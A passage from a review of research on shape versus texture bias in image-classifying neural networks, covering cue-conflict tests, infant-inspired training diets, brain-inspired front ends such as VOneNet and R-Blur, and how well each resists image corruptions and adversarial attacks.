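Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by raising shape bias without style transfer. They trained a smaller network on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the outlines in each photograph and contain almost no texture. They trained other networks on edge maps with painting styles applied, or on half-and-half blends of those stylized edges and the original photographs. They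 then trained each network further with ordinary photographs added. The experiment used 20 ImageNet classes, and every network was about 87% accurate on uncorrupted images.

The table gives the decisions on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy on 15 corruptions. The shape bias column is calculated from the two counts beside it.

| Training pictures | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) |
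|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.69 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.01 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.55 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 78.96 |

Training on edge maps more than quadrupled the number of shape decisions, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell slightly. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy on them, with far fewer shape decisions. Every training set that included painting styles improved robustness to corruption. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles causes the improvement and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

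The study ranked the networks by their number of shape decisions, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylized photographs. The usual measure, shape decisions as a share of all shape and texture decisions, reverses that order because the network trained on stylized photographs made almost no texture decisions. Training on edge maps raised both measures without making the network more robust, so the conclusion that greater shape bias does not by itself improve robustness holds on either one.

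A further test adjusted only the scale and offset of the signals in the normalisation layers of a network trained on ordinary photographs, leaving its learned filters unchanged. Adjusting these settings on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on them from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on stylized pictures raised its shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had therefore already learned shape features and blur-resistant features but gave them little weight.

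### Shape bias and adversarial attacks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) extended the question to adversarial attacks. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, so differences in architecture could not explain the results. One was trained on Stylized-ImageNet and had a shape bias of 0.81, and many others were adversarially trained. The researchers tested each network on clean pictures, corrupted pictures, sketches and other artistic renderings, and pictures attacked with PGD.

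Clean accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with how well they recognised sketches and renderings, but not with resistance to corruptions or attacks. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 0.5 performed best under attack, and those that leaned further towards either shape or texture did worse.

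The most robust networks had all been adversarially trained. The Stylized-ImageNet network had not, and it was less robust than they were despite its much higher shape bias. Adversarial training can raise shape bias as a side effect, which would explain why robustness and shape bias sometimes appear together. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that comparing existing networks cannot rule out a causal effect of shape bias on robustness. They also suggest that interpretability could be a separate reason to increase shape bias, but they did not test this.

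A more recent method did slightly improve adversarial robustness. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and therefore capture edges more reliably than texture. They trained a network both on ordinary photographs and to imitate the outputs of a network trained on event data. Its decisions on cue-conflict images became close to people's, but its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

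The network outperformed an ordinary one under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of up to 1/255. The researchers did not test larger limits or AutoAttack, and they limit their claim to the attacks they tested. Crawford and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that most successful attacks of this size on an ordinary network exploited bugs specific to that network. The gain could therefore come from the new network having fewer such bugs rather than much more robust features.

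### The frequencies people use

Texture is mostly fine detail and shape is mostly coarse, so researchers can also compare people with networks by the scale of detail each uses. They describe this scale by spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles that fit across a picture. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks needed to recognise objects.

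Researchers converted 1,100 ImageNet pictures to low-contrast greyscale and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest). For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. If weak noise in a band was enough, the person or network depended on that band. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and called the range it covered the person's or network's channel.

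The human channel was one octave wide, as earlier studies had found for recognising letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels were between 2.3 and almost 6 octaves wide. A 6-octave channel spans a 64-fold range of frequencies, so noise far too coarse or too fine to affect a person can still disrupt the network.

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. The channel's width, its centre and its sensitivity to noise together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias. (These scores are not comparable with those above, because Subramanian and colleagues define shape bias as the share of all images classified by shape. The invented network with 150 shape decisions would score 12.5% instead of 25%.)

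The relationship was reversed for adversarial robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks, the same three properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, but the more robust networks had wider channels. These networks shared one architecture and differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so this training, the most effective defence, probably widened the channel and made the networks less like people on this measure.

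Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's spatial-frequency channel to the human width might make it more robust, but their own results give little support for this. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that training networks towards the human channel lowered their adversarial robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the channel measurements with more pictures and all 1,000 classes. They found many outliers, and the channel's centre did not correlate with results on any of their benchmarks.

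### Removing one cue at a time

All this work assumes that standard networks are biased towards texture in the first place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that. They argue that cue-conflict images favour texture for networks and shape for people:

- The texture often includes pieces of outline, so a "texture" decision may really depend on local shape.
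- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more influence on a network that gathers evidence from the whole picture.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow texture when the cues conflict because texture is more conspicuous, yet still classify ordinary pictures well without it. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

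Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 pictures under these conditions. This time people chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
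| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, but almost three quarters when local shape was disrupted by shuffling pieces of the image. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so this result is strong evidence that ResNet-50 needs more than texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

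However, Burgert and colleagues did not suppress the two cues equally. By their measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle removed about 82% of the shape information, while almost the same smoothing filter removed only about 48% of the texture. Part of the larger loss from shuffling may therefore reflect how much more of its target cue it removed. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

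People kept 76.3% of their accuracy on pictures cut into 36 shuffled pieces, so they can recognise objects from fragments when the overall outline is gone. This also complicates the idea that people rely on shape while networks rely on texture. Training a network to depend on outlines alone would not reproduce this ability.

### Problems with the test images

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, think the original test addressed a useful question but used unreliable images. They had 88 people identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people often cannot identify the texture, their high shape bias may partly reflect the quality of the images.

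They also object that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second network is far better at using both cues. The score can also rise when a network has learned nothing about shape and has only become worse at recognising texture.

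Another problem is that the test counts only its own 16 categories and ignores the rest of the network's 1,000 classes. Averaged over many CNNs, accuracy on cue-conflict images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the 16 categories, but 4% and 21% with all the classes. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 40% and 16%, respectively, for the same networks and images.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the original test that shows shape and texture in separate images, uses all 1,000 classes, and scores each cue by how high the correct answer ranks. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture, so critics of the original test disagree about what should replace it.

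### What the original measure can still show

Two control experiments in the original paper address some of these objections. In one, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. People still relied on shape, while the networks showed a weaker texture bias than before. Background texture therefore probably accounted for some, but not all, of the difference between networks and people.

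In the other control, people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and click on the texture category. The silhouette icons do not easily explain this, because the texture category had an icon too, but the difficulty of identifying some textures might explain it.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as any region whose visual statistics stay the same from place to place, and they counted a crowd of bottles as a bottle texture. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape is texture under this definition. Both groups found that standard networks depend more than people do on small-scale patterns that are easy to disrupt.

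Preference and reliance are also different properties, so a result about one does not refute a result about the other. Kihara and colleagues tested both and treat the tests as complementary. Their network made more shape decisions than an ordinary one and lost accuracy more sharply as they shuffled pictures into finer pieces. The cue-conflict test is therefore most defensible as a way to compare preferences between networks on the same images. A rise in shape decisions from 22% to 81% after a change in training data is hard to dismiss as an artefact of those images, but it is easier to interpret when researchers also report how often the network recognised each cue.

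### Newer models and other kinds of picture

Newer networks are closer to people, at least in how much they rely on each cue. Of the 12 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, the closest was CLIP, which learned from photographs paired with written descriptions. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when they disrupted local shape, almost the same as people. This figure measures reliance and is not a shape bias score. The CLIP network they tested has 87 million parameters, which is small compared with current vision-language models.

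Subramanian and colleagues found higher shape bias in vision transformers and in some convolutional networks trained at larger scale. But scale alone does not guarantee it. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a ResNet-50 trained on about 100 million additional images had a shape bias of 0.21, the same as the ordinary network's.

A preference for shape is also more useful for some tasks than others. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite pictures, it relied much more on texture, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the colour medical datasets they tried. They also cite a warning from earlier work on skin lesions that biasing a network towards shape may be counterproductive there.

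## Training that imitates how infant sight develops

Another way to steer a network towards shape is to copy the conditions in which people learn to see, rather than train it on stylized pictures or edge maps, which are unlike what a child sees. Newborns have blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless vision that improves over years, whereas a standard network trains on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat, Cichy and Kietzmann developed the developmental visual diet (DVD), a training method that starts with pictures degraded to match a newborn's vision and gradually improves them to match an adult's. They released the work in 2025 and revised it in 2026. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026), it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Kietzmann was convinced that networks lack robustness because their training makes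 them depend on texture.

The evidence that this method makes networks favour shape is strong. The evidence that it protects them against an attacker is much weaker.

### What the network sees at each age

The method changes only the training pictures. The researchers collected published measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25, and fitted a smooth curve to each ability. Each curve controls one change to the pictures.

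To imitate poor acuity, they blur the picture with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The width of the filter in pixels is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where w is the width of the picture in pixels and x is the acuity. An acuity of 20/600 means that a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. Halving the acuity doubles the blur.

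Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. Any picture can be broken down into waves of light and dark of different widths and directions, and a wave's power measures how strong it is. At age t, in months, the method deletes every wave whose power is below the threshold

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max\left(\left|t/\lambda\right|,\, 1\right)}$$

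Here P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and C_t is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the adult level. The constant β sets the threshold at birth. The denominator stays at 1 for the first λ months and can then lower the threshold further. This filter removes faint detail at any scale, unlike blurring, which removes fine detail even when it is strong.

For colour, the method mixes the picture with a grey copy of itself, using a colour sensitivity S_t that rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adults:

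$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\, I_{\text{RGB}}$$

Another setting, α, is the number of months the network ages in each epoch, or pass through the training pictures. All the networks trained for 300 epochs. The shape variant, DVD-S, ages one month per epoch, so it reaches the age of 25 only at the end of training. An intermediate variant, DVD-B, ages two months per epoch and reaches 25 halfway through. The performance variant, DVD-P, ages four months per epoch and reaches 25 after 75 epochs. The variants also differ in β and λ.

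Suppose DVD-B, with a β of 0.0001, processes a picture 224 pixels wide at birth and again at two years (epoch 12). In the table, a two-year-old has an acuity of 20/60, half an adult's contrast sensitivity and 60% of an adult's colour sensitivity. These are round numbers for illustration, not values from the fitted curves.

| | Newborn | Two years old |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the blur filter, in pixels | 9.0 | 0.9 |
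| Contrast threshold, as a share of the strongest wave's power | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Red, green and blue values of a pixel that starts as 200, 40, 40 | 88, 88, 88 | 155, 59, 59 |

A wave with 0.00007 times the strongest wave's power is therefore missing from the newborn's picture but present in the two-year-old's. By age 25, the threshold is zero, the colour is complete and the blur is about 0.3 pixels wide.

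### Shape bias and hidden shapes

The main experiments trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. DVD-P raised both, to 0.70 and 65.03%. DVD-S reached a shape bias of 0.90, close to people's, but lost some accuracy. The shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 object categories in the cue-conflict test, so they are not exactly comparable with scores that pool all the decisions.

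In DVD-B, a strong shape bias appeared by the equivalent of 20 months and largely persisted even as sharper pictures made texture available again. The method also raised shape bias in other architectures, including vision transformers, and in self-supervised networks.

The researchers chose values of α, β and λ by comparing accuracy with shape bias on a smaller dataset, so the high scores on cue-conflict images partly reflect this tuning. However, they used the same values on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, and they also tested the networks on a different kind of picture.

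That test, IllusionBench, hides 16 shapes, such as a guitar or a panda, in scenes such as a medieval village or the ocean. The buildings or waves are arranged to form the object's outline. The researchers counted how often a network's answer matched the hidden shape and how often it matched the scene. DVD networks recognised more of the shapes than the other models tested, and their internal representations grouped the pictures by shape. A network trained on stylized photographs had a high shape bias but recognised the hidden shapes poorly. These results support the claim that the diet changed how networks process shape, and not only which cue they follow on one set of images.

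The comparison with large vision-language models is less informative. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, which newer models have since replaced. They told each model to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and did not ask it to look for a hidden object, so a model that named the scene may have detected the shape too.

The researchers also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks' decisions. The maps for DVD networks focused more on the object than those for ordinary or adversarially trained networks. This makes the explanations more plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

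### The order of the pictures and the role of contrast

To test whether the order of the degraded pictures matters or whether they help simply by adding variety, the researchers trained DVD-B on the same range of simulated ages in random order. From the 20-month point onwards, the network trained in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias. This result held on average over three training runs, but it does not show that the order also improved robustness.

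They then trained networks with every combination of the three changes. Contrast sensitivity alone gave about the same shape bias as the full diet. It also improved robustness the most. Blur and colour alone helped with some blurred or compressed pictures but did little against noise. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little. The researchers say contrast has such a large effect because strong, coarse waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little besides uniform texture.

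This finding challenges earlier work, which had concentrated on blur. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) describes two opposing results from 2018. Vogelsang and colleagues found that early blur improved face recognition and made networks combine information over larger areas, whereas Achille and colleagues found that it permanently reduced accuracy. Raj and Gandhi's blur-only method partly supports both results, since it lowered error on corrupted pictures and slightly raised it on clean ones.

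The CIFAR-10 training schedule had 13 epochs with strong blur, 27 with mostly weaker blur and 160 with mostly sharp pictures. The later stages still included some blurred pictures. The table compares this schedule with several alternatives, using a smaller network, ResNet-18.

| Training | Error on clean pictures (%) | Error on corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.43 | 24.60 |
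| Blurred to sharp | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| Sharp to blurred | 14.95 | 35.98 |
| 20% blurred pictures throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |

The reversed schedule did worst, which is unsurprising because it ended with 160 epochs of strong blur and was tested on sharp pictures. The last row, where 20% of the pictures were blurred throughout training, is a fairer control. Its corruption error was only 0.44 percentage points higher than that of the infant-like order. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from including blurred pictures in the training data rather than from their order.

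Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, found a larger effect of order. They trained self-supervised networks on object videos that changed from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp as training progressed. In an experiment that varied only colour, the normalised corruption error was 84.8% in the infant-like order, 87.3% in shuffled order and 94.1% in reverse.

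Cai and colleagues also tried the infant-like stages as a warm-up before standard training, using video from a camera worn by a child. Compared with standard training alone, this reduced the error on corrupted ImageNet pictures for three of four networks and barely changed it for the fourth. It raised shape bias, measured on only three object classes, by 0.1 to 9.3 percentage points, far less than DVD did. The gains may be smaller because Cai and colleagues left out contrast sensitivity, although their data and training methods also differed from DVD's.

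Their work supports the general idea of starting with poor vision, but it does not replicate DVD. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the full method, although its code is public.

### Corrupted pictures

Kietzmann's group tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures damaged by noise, blur or weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with reduced quality. Its accuracy under increasing Gaussian blur roughly followed that of 20 people. The blur result is the least surprising, because its training includes blurred pictures but no snow or random noise.

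The researchers attribute the improvement to shape-based processing. Robustness generally rose with shape bias, from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, but so did the time each network spent training on degraded pictures, because DVD-S ages most slowly. Mummadi and colleagues had used edge maps to increase shape bias, and this did not make networks more robust to corruption, so the degraded pictures themselves may account for some of the gain.

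### Attacks and random noise

The researchers also attacked the networks with PGD. At the strongest setting, the ordinary network was 11% accurate and DVD-B was 39% accurate. Against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, their accuracies were 17% and 40%.

These differences are large, but the attacks were very weak. The strongest setting for both was an ε of 0.001, apparently on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of the smallest colour step in an ordinary digital image (1/255), so saving the image in a standard format would round the change away. A common test limit on ImageNet, 4/255, is almost 16 times larger.

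The paper also reports better resistance to "black-box attacks", which in its tests were random Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, so the tests measure corruption robustness. The term usually means attacks in which someone searches for a harmful change to the input by observing a network's outputs.

Neither the main text nor the supplement tests DVD against AutoAttack or an attack designed for the method, so a stronger attack could lower the 39%. The results show that DVD helps against very small gradient-based changes, but they do not establish its robust accuracy at the usual limits.

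There is no particular reason to suspect gradient masking in DVD, which alters pictures only during training. The finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 that receives sharp pictures, with no added randomness or blocked gradients, so AutoAttack would be easy to run. The missing AutoAttack test still matters because overconfidence can mask gradients even in an ordinary network. An earlier blur-based method was tested more thoroughly. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports results against a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The tests also averaged gradients over random draws and bypassed the blur when computing them, and they found no sign of masking.

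The DVD paper compares its method with adversarial training at ε values of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computing time as DVD. DVD did as well or better on most kinds of image corruption, but adversarial training did better on compressed images. With strong salt-and-pepper noise, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks did better against attacks that used their gradients.

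The researchers conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to black-box attacks and that DVD is a competitive alternative. Those attacks were random noise, so the comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that DVD takes less compute to gain corruption robustness. Adversarial training remains the better-supported choice for someone who expects an attacker.

Raj and Gandhi's blur-only method also gave little protection in a harder test, reducing the success rate of a PGD attack at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 from 54.31% to 50.37%. Adding the blur schedule to adversarial training left the success rate at about 21% and raised the error on clean images from 6.24% to 9.01%.

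## Networks with a simulated eye or visual cortex

The developmental visual diet changes only the training pictures, and the resulting network is an ordinary one. Other researchers have built simulated parts of the eye or brain into the network itself, so every picture passes through them, including an attacker's. Such a front end may make the network rely on features that a small change to the picture cannot alter, or it may only disrupt the gradients that the attacker needs. These two effects are easy to confuse because real neurons saturate, fire noisily and receive a constantly moving image, and copying any of these properties can interfere with gradients.

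### Saturated units modelled on dendrites

One explanation of adversarial examples is that an artificial unit adds up a great many weighted inputs, so an attacker who changes each input slightly can shift the total a lot. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pointed out that only tens or hundreds of inputs can sum this way in dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs. Beyond that, parts of the dendrite act like switches that are either well below or well above their threshold, so a small change rarely flips them.

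Nayebi and Ganguli did not simulate dendrites. They pushed the units of ordinary networks into a switch-like state by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \phi_c\left(h_i^l\right)$$

Here h is the summed input to unit i in layer l, D is the number of layers and N_l is the number of units in layer l. The function φ_c measures how far the unit is from a flat part of its activation function. The weight λ rises from zero during training. For the sigmoid function σ, which maps any input to a value between 0 and 1, φ_c is the slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)).

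They tested the networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the one-step fast gradient sign method with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range. Their convolutional network correctly classified 99.33% of the clean digits and 98.45% of the attacked ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 5.62% of the attacked digits, and an adversarially trained one 83.83%.

Soon afterwards, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, showed why the attack had probably failed. They trained a three-layer sigmoid network with the same penalty and found that more than 98% of its gradient values were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so the attack left them unchanged, and the network's 96.6% accuracy "under attack" was mostly accuracy on unaltered digits.

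If a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40, its output differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a computer rounds the difference away and calculates a slope of zero. Dividing the input by 10 gives an output of 0.98 and a slope of about 0.02, which is easy to compute. Brendel and Bethge reduced their units' inputs in a similar way when they calculated the gradient, then tested the original saturated network on the resulting pictures. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%. With a similar correction for a network with a different activation function, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

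The penalty had trained the network to minimise the slope that the attack uses. But a function can be flat almost everywhere, like a staircase, and it resists small changes only if the next step is far away. Nayebi and Ganguli had also found that their networks kept different digits far apart in their internal representations, and they thought this contributed to the robustness. Brendel and Bethge's networks had similar weights and activations, and the corrected attack still worked on them. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and did not test a convolutional network, so they claimed only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be real.

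### A fixed model of the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) measured how well 30 networks could predict the responses of 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks that predicted them better kept more of their accuracy under very weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 when the three adversarially trained networks were excluded.

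Instead of training a network on recordings from the cortex, they then built a model of V1 and put it in place of a standard network's first block. The model's weights stay fixed while the rest of the network learns in the usual way. The combined network, called VOneNet, processes a picture in three steps:

- **Filtering.** The picture passes through 512 Gabor filters, each of which responds to light and dark stripes of a particular width and direction in a small part of the picture. The researchers drew the filters' properties at random from distributions measured in real V1 neurons.
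- **Simple and complex cells.** Half the filters act as simple cells, which set negative responses to zero. The other half act as complex cells. These combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the response depends little on exactly where the stripes fall.
- **Noise.** Each unit receives random noise with a variance equal to its activation, because the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean. The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, so a unit at that level gets noise with a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57. The noise is larger than the signal, and it stays on after training.

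The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet. The attack column averages over PGD attacks limited in three norms. The last row is calculated from the differences Dapello and colleagues report.

| Network (all ResNet-50) | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Adversarial noise and stylized pictures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
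| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

VOneNet was almost as accurate as an adversarially trained network under attack, and 9.3 percentage points more accurate on clean images. But none of the ℓ∞ attacks exceeded 1/255, a quarter of the limit used in the adversarial training, so the results may not be as close for larger perturbations. VOneNet's accuracy on corrupted images improved by only 1.2 percentage points.

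Without the noise, VOneNet's advantage over the ordinary network under attack shrinks from 34.7 points to 4.1. But noise alone does not explain the whole result, because when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, it gave less than half of VOneNet's improvement on attacked and corrupted pictures combined. They also trained a VOneNet with noise and switched the noise off before attacking it, and the network kept more than half of its gain under attack. This is their most informative test, because noise that is switched off cannot interfere with the attacker's gradients. The result suggests that training with noise led the later layers to learn features that are harder to disturb.

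The evidence that the front end has to resemble V1 closely is weaker. When the researchers drew the filters' properties from uniform distributions instead of the measured ones, accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by 1.1 points, but accuracy under attack did not fall. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a larger effect for the same change on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where robustness to corruption fell by 8.72% in relative terms. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach to the stages of vision before the cortex, but its VOneNets for Tiny ImageNet have no noise, the component that had helped most against attacks.

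### Attacking a network that gives random answers

A noisy network produces a different gradient each time it processes the same picture, so one gradient may point the attacker in a poor direction. Dapello and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of the attack. They wrote the noise as a separate random number multiplied by a factor that depends on the unit's activation, which lets the gradient pass through the noisy layer. They also checked that larger changes to the picture eventually reduced accuracy to 0% and that attacks with more steps reduced accuracy more.

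These checks rule out the complete failure of gradients found in the saturated networks, but not partial masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end with no biological motivation that resisted gradient attacks even though it was fully differentiable and its gradients contained no infinite or undefined values. Only 10 to 30% of the gradients were small.

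Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks, all VOneNets, because AutoAttack would not run on them. Their doubt about these networks' robustness is reasonable, since Dapello and colleagues had relied on PGD. But AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised networks, so the failure may have more to do with the software's compatibility with the noisy layer than with how easily a VOneNet can be fooled.

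The attacks on VOneNet averaged only ten random draws, which is a more specific reason for doubt. In a later study of a different noisy defence, attacks kept improving until they averaged about 100 draws per step. Ten may have been enough for VOneNet, whose noise is different, but a test with more draws would be better evidence than AutoAttack's failure.

### Blurred edges and a moving gaze

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* provides a separate test of the V1 front end and introduces another, R-Blur, which imitates the retina. People see sharply in less than 1% of their visual field, around the point where they are looking. R-Blur adds noise to the picture and makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs both copies more with distance from a chosen fixation point, then mixes them so that colour also fades with distance. Once the network is trained,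 a model that predicts where people would look chooses five fixation points in each picture, and the network averages its scores over them.

The study compared R-Blur with the V1 front end and with R-Warp, which samples the picture densely near the fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. It attacked all of them with AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size, using ℓ∞ limits of up to 0.008 (about 2/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over several attack sizes.

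| Network | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 | 0.1 | 33.6 |
| R-Warp | 67.7 | 2.2 | 32.5 |
| V1 front end from VOneNet | 68.7 | 11.9 | 35.8 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 43.5 | 34.2 |

The V1 front end still helped, but it no longer came close to matching adversarial training. These networks had a different architecture from ResNet-50, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Dapello and colleagues. The larger attacks are still the most likely reason for the gap, and they are closer to the sizes researchers normally use.

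R-Blur did best on corrupted pictures and second best under attack, but it had the lowest clean accuracy, slightly below adversarial training. The study attributes part of this drop in accuracy to poorly chosen fixation points. With ideal fixation points, clean accuracy would come within 2% of the ordinary network's.

As with VOneNet, much of the benefit came from noise. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the noise added during training mattered most, followed by the blur that increases with distance and then the use of several fixation points. Blurring the whole picture equally helped very little. Adding noise is also a defence on its own, so researchers need to show that a biological front end adds something beyond noise.

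R-Blur partly passes that test. The researchers used a method that classifies 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and calculates how far an attacker could change the picture without altering the most common answer. The resulting guarantee, which holds with at least 99.9% probability, applies to the most common answer and not to a single answer from the network. Gradient masking cannot inflate the guarantee because it does not depend on any attack.

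On 200 images from each of two datasets, R-Blur's certified accuracy was close to its measured accuracy under attack. A network trained only with noise did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise was as strong as the training noise, but R-Blur did better when the test noise was twice as strong, by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet at the largest radius. An R-Blur network trained without noise reached more than half the certified accuracy of the full version. The blur and the fading colours therefore appear to give some real protection, though much less than adversarial training does.

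### Many resolutions at once

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most ambitious claim for a design inspired by the eye. They argued that people never classify a single still frame, because the eye makes tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades and an object looks sharper or more blurred depending on where its image falls on the retina. An attacker would have to fool a person in all these views at once.

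Their network therefore receives four versions of each small photograph, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all enlarged to the same size. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

The network also combines predictions from its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still represent a dog. They trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the results using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores. The final score for each class is a middle value of its adjusted scores across layers, such as the median or the third highest.

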